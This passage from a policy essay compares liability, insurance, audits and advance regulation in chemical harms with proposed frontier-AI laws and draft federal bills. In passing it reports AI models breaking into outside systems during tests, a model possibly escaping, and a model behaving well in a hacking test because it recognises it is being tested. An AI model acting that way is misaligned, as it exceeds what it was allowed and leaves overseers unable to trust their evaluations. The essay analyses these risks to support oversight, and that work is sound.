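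Bilott also sued on behalf of people who had drunk the water. In the 2004 settlement, DuPont paid $70 million, agreed to filter the water and funded a panel of three independent epidemiologists. The panel studied about 69,000 people and, by 2012, had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Under the settlement, DuPont could not dispute that PFOA could cause the diseases the panel linked to it, and residents gave up claims for any others. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

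This arrangement avoided having hundreds of juries decide the same scientific question and produced a study that no regulator had ordered, but it took eight years. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay public water suppliers between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion, mostly for testing and filtering, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay about $1.2 billion.

The EPA set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024. Opponents challenged the limits in court, and the argument was scheduled for September 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The EPA also designated PFOA and a similar chemical, PFOS, as hazardous substances under the Superfund law. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS Under CERCLA* (2026) describes this as the agency's first use of that power. The designation lets people claim cleanup costs from those responsible for contamination.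 Superfund liability is generally strict and can apply even if the dumping was legal at the time, so a similar law might have made the tannery in *Cambridge Water* pay.

In August 2026 another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation. The statute covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the court took "may" to mean a possibility of danger. The EPA didn't have to prove that harm was certain, though the risk had to be "serious and real, not hypothesized". *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty* (Jaffe, 2026) traces this power to a ruling fifty years earlier. The proof a statute requires can matter as much as how dangerous the chemical is. Less than a month after the PFAS decision, the methylene chloride rule failed under TSCA, even though that solvent can kill within hours.

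### How insurers responded

Older liability policies typically covered injuries that occurred during the policy year, whenever the victim made a claim. When a disease developed over 30 years, it was unclear which year's policy applied. In an influential 1981 decision, an American court held that every insurer whose policy was in force between the first exposure and the appearance of the disease could have to pay. Insurers therefore owed money on policies they had priced decades earlier without considering asbestos. Asbestos and pollution claims helped bring the insurance market Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

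Insurers had already begun to narrow their cover. From the early 1970s, standard American policies excluded pollution unless it was "sudden and accidental". Courts disagreed about whether a leak that had lasted for years could count as sudden if nobody expected it, so insurers removed the exception in the mid-1980s. They also excluded asbestos, and since 2023 they have had a standard clause for excluding PFAS.

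These exclusions limited insurers' losses, but an insurer that doesn't cover pollution has no financial incentive to prevent it. Specialist policies can restore that incentive where the risk is easy to inspect, as with fuel tanks. The asbestos and PFAS exclusions followed large claims, whereas insurers have started excluding AI before any comparable loss.

### Inspecting hazardous plants

Explosions and toxic leaks are easier to regulate because people can usually see that something has gone wrong, and where. The EPA's Risk Management Program requires roughly 12,000 American plants to plan for their worst possible accident, and most must also audit their own compliance every three years. The EPA reports that serious accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 (cited in Holland & Knight, 2026). The agency credits the program's existing rules, but there is no comparison group to show what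 would have happened without them.

*Third‐Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* (Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang, 2002) proposes combining private inspections with insurance. Suppose officials can visit only 50 of 1,000 plants a year. If 800 of the safer plants pay for private inspections in return for cheaper insurance and fewer official visits, officials can visit a quarter of the remaining 200. *A third party approach to environmental regulation*, a dissertation on the same EPA programme, adds that inspections help insurers tell safe customers from dangerous ones and reduce moral hazard.

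Researchers and officials tried private inspections in Delaware and Pennsylvania, but such pilots can test only whether the scheme is practical. There is about one reportable accident a year for every 100 plants, so even if inspections halved the rate at 100 plants, the drop would be hard to distinguish from luck.

In 2017 the EPA began requiring outside audits of plants that had had an accident. It withdrew the requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal it signed in February, would either abolish the requirement or limit it to plants with two accidents in five years. Under the second option, the EPA would collect data on the results and end the requirement after ten years. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that the proposal would also remove a "cooling-off" period for auditors. That seems unwise given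 how auditors in Gujarat behaved when they depended on the plants they audited for work. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) described a final rule as expected later in the year. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) reports that a lawsuit over the 2024 rule is on hold in the meantime.

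The EPA's main argument is that it lacks data showing that outside audits would help. It is partly responsible for this, because it withdrew the 2017 requirement before plants had to comply. The 2024 version doesn't apply until May 2027. The EPA says the audits it has imposed in settlements with individual companies brought a "clear direct benefit", but they were too few to generalise from. It also worries, reasonably, that a bad audit could distract a plant from its real problems.

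Its claim that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident is less convincing. Of the 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years, whereas about 6% of all plants had any accident in the decade to 2023. The plants with repeat accidents may be larger or more complicated, which would also be a good reason to inspect them. Abolishing the audits would save industry about $7.5 million a year, roughly 3% of the savings from the whole proposal.

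### Paying forty years later

Thirty-eight years passed between the Raybestos letter and Borel's victory, and 43 between DuPont's first animal results and its first large settlement. Such delays weaken deterrence even when the company eventually pays in full. At an interest rate of 7%, a company can cover a $1 billion bill due in 40 years by setting aside about $67 million today. In Shavell's model, that delay has the same effect on deterrence as a 7% chance of being sued. A manager who plans to retire in ten years may ignore the bill.

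An advance rule could have taken effect sooner, but TSCA left the EPA to prove the danger with evidence that companies were hiding or that nobody had gathered. The burden of proof doesn't fully explain the delay, since the EU had banned asbestos by 2005, before REACH existed. The Superfund decision also shows that a regulator can meet the burden if the law requires a realistic amount of proof. But when a harm takes decades to appear, a regulator that must wait for conclusive evidence will act decades late.

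Early on, liability was most useful as a source of information. Lawsuits exposed the Raybestos letter and DuPont's research, and funded the study that linked PFOA to disease. An advance rule requiring companies to do the research and publish it could have produced the same information sooner.

### Sudden and slow harms from AI

Case B, in which models broke into real systems during testing, resembles an accident at a chemical plant because the break-ins were sudden, the developer was running its own equipment, and it had records of what happened. A regulator could borrow from the plant rules by requiring an outside inspection after every break-in. The data theft in Case A is also a distinct event, though it may be harder to trace to a model. However, with fewer than a dozen large developers, showing that inspections prevent accidents would be even harder than in the chemical pilots.

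Other AI harms could be more like those of asbestos. If years of relying on chatbots damaged children's ability to learn, for example, the effect might appear only after they had used several companies' models. Mesothelioma indicates exposure to asbestos, and doctors can measure PFAS in blood, but a child's poor reading wouldn't show which model had contributed to it. Victims would therefore depend on the companies' records. The Raybestos letter was 42 years old when lawyers found it, but when developers redact documents, SB 53 requires them to keep the full versions for only five years. Requiring them to keep safety research for several decades would cost little.

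In Case C, where nobody has named the harm, even "no data, no market" helps only if one of the required tests happens to reveal it. A less famous part of REACH is more promising. It lets the EU list a substance as of very high concern just because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, before anyone has shown that it is toxic. This matters because if such a substance turns out to be harmful, it will be too late to remove it. The EU listed a PFAS called PFHxS on these grounds in 2017.

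A legislature could similarly demand more evidence before a developer takes a step it can't reverse, such as publishing a powerful model's weights. The legislature wouldn't have to predict what might go wrong. The requirement would delay many harmless models, and it wouldn't prevent a sudden catastrophe from a model that the developer could have switched off the next day.

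## How the layers can weaken one another

A legislature that demands more evidence from developers may offer concessions in return. For example, it may protect developers that supply the evidence from lawsuits, which would weaken liability. Audits and insurance can also interfere with the other layers.

### Compliance defences

A compliance defence, or safe harbour, shields a company from some or all liability if it met a stated standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) contained an unusually strong one, which would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion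 in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting by itself in a way that would be a crime for a person. Because the defence covered only harms this large, a qualifying developer could still have been sued for negligence if its model killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100.

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Law professor Anat Lior objected that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

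Milder defences are easier to justify. Few developers will volunteer for a demanding standard if all they get from it is a record of their failures. Legal protection gives them a reason to join, which is the bargain *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes. A defence also tells developers in advance what a court will accept.

A legal defence based on meeting a standard may cover more harms than the standard does. The protocol in SB 3444 had to describe tests only for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, but the bill's liability shield had no such limit. If a model acting alone had killed hundreds of people in a way nobody had thought to test for, the developer could have met every condition for the shield without doing anything about that danger.

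A broad defence would take little from victims in Case C under current American law, because nobody has named the harm and a negligence claim would probably fail anyway. They would lose much more if the legislature had followed Germany's medicines law and made developers pay for unforeseeable harm. The defence would also hurt victims in a larger version of Case B, where a careful company could have foreseen a danger that the people who wrote the standard did not. It would also remove a reason to look for dangers, since an immune developer would save nothing by paying for the $2 million search described earlier.

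| Form of protection | Effect on a claim | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Blocks it if the company met the conditions | Show that the company broke a condition or acted recklessly |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts by assuming the company isn't liable | Produce evidence to the contrary |
| Evidence of care | The jury may count compliance in the company's favour | Argue that the standard was too low |
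| Protection for listed hazards only | Applies only to dangers that someone checked | Sue as usual over anything else |

Under HB 628, a bill before the Ohio Legislature, the state's attorney general would license independent verification organisations. A developer whose system passed their checks would have a rebuttable presumption in its favour in cases of injury or property damage. Hadfield and Freedman favour this model in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*. Freedman runs Fathom, which testified for the bill, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page.

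The Ohio bill also requires each verifier to list the risks it will check and give a measurable definition of acceptable mitigation for each, according to the text published by the Ohio Legislature. A legislature could limit the defence to the listed risks. A developer that passed a test for bioweapons assistance would then be protected in a bioweapons case, but not if its model caused a harm that wasn't listed. Extending the defence to unlisted harms would reward developers for precautions that nobody had checked, though developers would complain that those are the harms they most want protection from.

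### Evidence that ends up in court

Suppose an auditor advises a developer to check its testing partner's internet connections, and the developer puts it off. If a model then escapes, that advice becomes strong evidence for the victims. Illinois's audit requirement will produce many such documents. According to Latham & Watkins, each annual audit report must describe any material deviation from the Act, give the reasons for it and recommend improvements. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but a victim with an ordinary negligence claim might still obtain the report. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but nothing in AGORA's copy of SB 53 stops a court from ordering a developer to hand one over.

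After a data breach, companies' lawyers often respond to this risk by limiting what investigators write down. Legal privilege can also keep the work of the lawyers' consultants from the other side in a lawsuit. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people. One lawyer used to have a written report about 75% of the time, but went without one at least 75% of the time after a ruling about a breach report from the bank Capital One. Another interviewee described a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". The study didn't measure whether these practices made companies less secure, and the lawyers mostly thought that spoken advice worked just as well.

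Privilege also discourages companies from sharing what they learn. A legal guide on JD Supra warns that giving a report to regulators or insurers can forfeit that privilege. But the public learned of DuPont's research on PFOA through lawsuits, and a company that could keep all its safety work secret would have little to fear from ignoring it.

Aviation protects some safety information without protecting all of it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government responded with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach can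 usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Claimants can't use its conclusions about the cause in a damages case, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

Protected reporting does the least harm when it covers near misses, because there is usually no victim to lose compensation. It also suits Case C, since pilots using NASA's reporting system can report anything that seemed odd. But NASA's system protects individuals, who might have died in the accident they are warning about. AI executives have less at stake personally, so protecting engineers who report would be safer than offering an amnesty to their employers.

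For incidents that cause harm, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) proposes keeping the investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, but requiring the company to disclose specified evidence and analysis. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), the company couldn't lose this protection by sharing its findings, and the protection wouldn't cover security measures from before the incident.

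A rule for AI incidents might require developers to hand over transcripts, access logs and a timeline, while protecting investigators' opinions about what went wrong. Anthropic admitted after Case B that leaving out certain training exercises had been a mistake, an admission that a lawyer handling the breach would probably have removed. Protecting such opinions would put victims at a disadvantage, because a million transcripts are of little use without analysis. A court could reduce that disadvantage by giving victims' experts secure access to the developer's systems.

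I would not extend the same secrecy to annual audits. A developer would have less reason to act on an auditor's warning if it knew it could ignore the warning for years and no court would ever see it.

### When insurers prefer lawyers to investigators

An insurer usually pays for a policyholder's lawyers as well as any damages, and it may save more by spending on lawyers than on investigations that prevent future harm. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim. Spending another $500,000 on lawyers would reduce the insurer's expected payment by $2 million, which the victim would lose. Spending the same amount on an investigation would prevent $4 million of future harm across the industry, but the insurer would save only $1 million because it covers a quarter of the industry, and the findings might help the claimant. The insurer therefore hires the lawyers, although society would gain more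 from the investigation.

Woods and colleagues found something similar in cyber insurance. A company that discovers a breach typically calls a hotline, often run by a law firm, which recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Most insurers accepted that rarely seeing these reports was in their interest, though a minority of underwriters complained that they couldn't learn which precautions worked.

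The arrangement has advantages. A small company with no plan gets experienced help at once, often at a discount of about 30%. Since few breaches lead to lawsuits, insurers could also ask for written findings in cases that are unlikely to reach court. A mutual insurer covering every AI developer would save the whole $4 million in the example, but it would still face the current claimant, so it would need some of the legal protection described above.

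Insurance also weakens liability more directly, by paying damages the developer would otherwise owe. A policy that left the developer to pay 20% of every loss would preserve some of the incentive to take care. Some American states go further and forbid insurance for punitive damages. If Weil's damages for near misses were uninsurable, they would deter rich developers more, but a startup might not be able to pay them.

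### When one layer replaces another

Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary self-regulation can reduce support for binding rules by making an industry look accountable when it isn't. Existing liability law can also reduce that support. The Trump administration, for example, has used it to argue against new rules.

Federal preemption can turn such an argument into law. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the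 dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that offered more in exchange for overriding state AI laws, including a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

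Replacing several state disclosure laws with one federal agency can be worthwhile. An agency able to stop a dangerous release might do more good than the state laws, and developers would have one set of forms to fill in. The risk is that the state laws lapse immediately, while the new agency is still hiring staff.

A modest law does not always prevent a stronger one. Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York and then added audits. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. Their experience with the earlier laws may have made the stronger one easier to accept.

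SB 53 contains a sensible safeguard for replacing one layer with another. California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and it must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting that standard. Congress could similarly displace a state duty only once an equally strict federal duty was in force. But SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

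### Do more layers mean more safety?

Suppose there are four layers, and each misses 20% of hazards. If they fail independently, the share of hazards that gets past all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. Now suppose 5% of hazards are invisible to every layer, and each layer misses 20% of the rest. The share that gets through is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

where c is the share that no layer can see, m is the share of visible hazards that each layer misses, and n is the number of layers. With these figures it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 5.2%, which is some thirty times as many as before.

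| Arrangement | Hazards that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 0.16% |
| Four layers, with 5% of hazards invisible to all | 5.15% |
| The same, with a fifth layer added | 5.03% |
| The same four layers, each missing only 10% of visible hazards | 5.01% |
| The same four layers, with 4% of hazards invisible instead of 5% | 4.15% |

Reducing the shared blind spot by one percentage point does about eight times as much good as adding a fifth layer, but the blind spot is the hardest part to measure. An official who tests the system with known hazards will find that it stops 99.84% of them, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is nearly perfect.

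This can happen even when every layer has some chance of catching every hazard. Suppose half of the hazards are easy to catch and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but about 0.75% of all hazards, almost all of them hard ones, now get past all four layers. That is nearly five times the figure for independent layers.

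### Why AI safeguards may miss the same things

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in essentially the same way. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law, so the auditor may miss a danger that the definition leaves out, and an insurer that relies on the audit could miss it too. Similarly, if a model behaves well in a hacking exercise because it recognises that it is being tested, everyone who relies on the result will be misled in the same way.

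Because auditors are scarce, developers, insurers and officials may also ask the same people for advice. In cyber insurance, four law firms had 38% of the working relationships with insurers that Woods and colleagues identified, and the leading firm worked with 80% of the insurers. If that firm's standard advice is bad, thousands of companies will receive it.

Most of the evidence comes from the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In Case B, the models' instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access. An auditor who read the test documents would have seen the same statement, and an insurer might have copied it from the audit. Anyone who tried to open an outside web page from the test environment would have found the error within a minute. An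 additional assessor is therefore most useful when they collect their own evidence, for example from network records, employees or the organisations that a model attacked.

Even a court, which acts after the harm, may repeat the mistake, because it will rely heavily on the tests and experts that missed the danger to decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The percentages are invented, and nobody can count the hazards that everyone has missed. The calculation also treats all hazards as equally serious, although the 5% that get through could be trivial or could include the worst catastrophe.

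A more basic problem is that only some of the layers work like filters, catching individual hazards. A rule can keep a particular model off the market, and an auditor can find a particular open connection. But a lawsuit comes after the harm that caused it, and an insurance payment doesn't undo that harm. Liability and insurance prevent harm mainly by changing how much care developers take, so it makes little sense to say that a court misses 20% of hazards and multiply that figure by an auditor's miss rate.

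The layers' real effect could be larger or smaller than multiplication suggests. A developer that fears lawsuits may give its auditors better access and pay for open-ended searches, which would improve the other layers and might shrink the shared blind spot from 5% to 4%. If a broad compliance defence removed that fear, the developer might cancel the searches, and the blind spot could grow even though the number of layers stayed the same.

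## Proposals that combine the tools for frontier AI

Most proposals for governing frontier AI combine an advance rule with some kind of outside check, and hardly any use insurance. The proposals disagree about who should set the standard, who should do the checking, who may stop a dangerous model and who should pay for the harm it does.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments should set the goals of AI regulation and license private organisations to work out how to reach them. Developers would have to hire one of these private regulators but could choose which. For example, the government might require that no more than one malicious hacking request in 10,000 succeed. One private regulator might make developers check their customers' identities, while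 another might make them scan what their models produce. The government would measure the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that missed the target.

Officials would need to know what result they want, but not how to achieve it. Developers would pay the regulators' fees, and victims would keep whatever claims they have now. In Case C, where nobody has named the harm, the government could define its goal in terms of deaths or damage, whatever the cause. But it would learn only after the harm that a private regulator had failed, and a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the regulator is effective. Private regulators would also compete for developers' business, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

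Ball proposes voluntary private oversight because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. The government would authorise several private bodies with different standards, costs and methods. If one of these bodies found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Developers could instead choose to stay under ordinary liability law.

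The protection would matter most in Case A, where a criminal uses a model to steal customer records. It wouldn't apply to Case B, where developers' own models broke into outside systems during tests, because no customer was misusing them. In Case C, a victim's rights would depend on whether a customer's misuse caused the harm, even if the private body had never checked for that kind of misuse.

Protection from lawsuits is worth having only if lawsuits are a real threat. Victims in Case A would already struggle to prove that a better safeguard would have stopped the theft, so they would give up little under Ball's plan. But developers would also have little reason to join. Stronger liability law would make the offer more attractive to developers, but victims would give up more.

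California considered a similar scheme in 2025. SB 813, from state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The original bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage, which is wider than Ball's protection against claims over misuse. The bill did not pass that year. Ohio's HB 628 follows the same design, but gives developers only a presumption that victims can rebut.

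### Public standards, with private help later

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage divides the problem into three parts: standards for what counts as safe enough, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do. Brundage prefers federal fines for breaking specific standards, but would add private incentives such as lower insurance premiums, customers' purchasing rules and investors' checks before large loans. Combining incentives helps because a company that isn't worried about lawsuits may still want government contracts, and because several independent enforcers are harder to capture than one.

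Brundage also points out that strong whistleblower protection makes silence informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is secretly breaking a standard. If its staff would expose a breach 80% of the time, a year without complaints lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would expose it 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

This triad is a checklist rather than a draft law, so it doesn't specify who could stop a model or compensate victims. It is also less useful in Case C, because nobody can write a standard for a harm that hasn't been named. Brundage separately recommends sharing information about incidents and making society more resilient to AI accidents, which would help more there.

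The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a much more detailed plan. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
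- hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The regulator could add areas but never remove one, and could not let the public's margin of safety fall from one round of standards to the next. It would write the standards with advice from developers.

ARI separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough, while the state laws tend to combine them. ARI would never delegate the second question to a private body.

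Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists. If one emerged, the government and an accredited verifier of the developer's choice would both examine each developer in each area. The government could later hand most of its share to a second verifier that it chose. Developers' fees would pass through a central fund, and marked differences between two examiners' findings would prompt a review. These arrangements closely resemble the reforms in Gujarat.

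In an emergency that the standards didn't cover, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Victims could sue under existing law, and passing an examination would give a developer no protection.

ARI's plan has one feature designed for something like Case C. Examiners must immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework addresses, and such a report can justify an emergency order. An examiner who noticed something new would therefore know to report it to someone with the power to act. But a court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, so emergency orders would not help with damage that builds up over many years.

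### The FRONTIER Act

Three bills to regulate frontier AI are now before Congress or in draft. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it.

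| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge continually whether its safety measures are adequate |

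The Commerce Department would set a framework's minimum contents, and the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring the public $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce that expected cost by $5 billion, but on a literal reading of the test, the developer wouldn't have to take it.

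Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a verifier that had assessed the model, unless they proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Instead, a verifier would risk losing its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. There is a reasonable case for this immunity, because a verifier with $50 million couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster anyway, and the prospect of ruin might keep good firms out of the business. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners were doing the same work, and remove it once the public depended on the verifiers. This seems better, because verifiers would be protected only while somebody else could catch their mistakes.

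The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground only by following the bill's procedure. That would be a significant change. ARI says the Trump administration now regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified.

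The July text covers Case B better than California's law does. A developer would have to report a "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A company might still argue that a model attacking the wrong target during a test was following its instructions, so the company had not lost control of it.

In Case C, the bill has much the same gap as California's SB 53, because it too covers only foreseeable risks from a single incident of a listed kind. The foreseeability requirement may not matter much for emergency orders, because a danger has usually become foreseeable by the time an official wants to stop it. The requirements that the risk come from a single incident, and that the incident be of a listed kind, are bigger obstacles.

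### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them.

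Licensing could help in Case C if developers had to prove their models safe, as makers of medicines do, but a licence required only before release would have come too late for Case B.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, and the only one with support from both parties (Maloy is a Republican). The government would set safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill comes closer to addressing Case B than a licence for release would, because it requires tests before internal use, though a first test can itself go wrong.

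The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule suits Case B well and might help some victims in Case C, because it specifies who acted but not what kind of harm resulted. It would help victims less when a criminal used a model exactly as planned, or when no particular action caused the harm. Congress would also need to state that developers are liable even if the harm was not foreseeable.

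Another provision would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Supporters mainly want to control AI systems that improve themselves, but slower growth would also help in Case C, because it would give people more time to notice problems that officials hadn't foreseen. However, a limit on growth would delay useful capabilities as well as dangerous ones, and officials have no obvious way to decide how much to slow it.

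### Anthropic's draft

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would make developers hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, and the Gujarat experiment suggests his concern is justified.

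To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluators'. The proposals differ a great deal in how quickly officials could act. Suppose they learn on a Monday that a model already in use poses an immediate danger:

- Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it that day if waiting for the developer's response was too dangerous. The order could last up to 45 days, and except on constitutional grounds the developer couldn't challenge it in court until the Secretary made it final.
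- Under ARI's plan, officials could also act that day, but would have to go to court by Thursday.
- Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the court had ruled.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The department would presumably raise that second harm itself, so the omission may matter less than the delay. Calvin also argues that the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are today, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

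Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, says the company has been targeted by a capricious executive branch. An official who can halt a model without a hearing could use that power against a company the president dislikes. ARI's 72-hour limit addresses this concern while keeping the model halted, so it is hard to justify going to court before halting a model.

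After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated research, which would help in cases like B. The draft looks like the weakest of these proposals in Case C, because the department would need to present a detailed case about a danger that nobody yet understands.

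### Should federal law replace state law?

The deal included preemption of state law from the start. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order on a national AI framework and White House recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

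Their 269-page draft came out in June, days after President Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the suspension spared laws of general application but could have displaced all three state frontier laws. The July bill narrowed the suspension to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Liability was not among them, so states could apparently still have passed stricter liability rules for AI developers.

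By December the three main bills no longer overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Under ARI's plan, which takes a middle course, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

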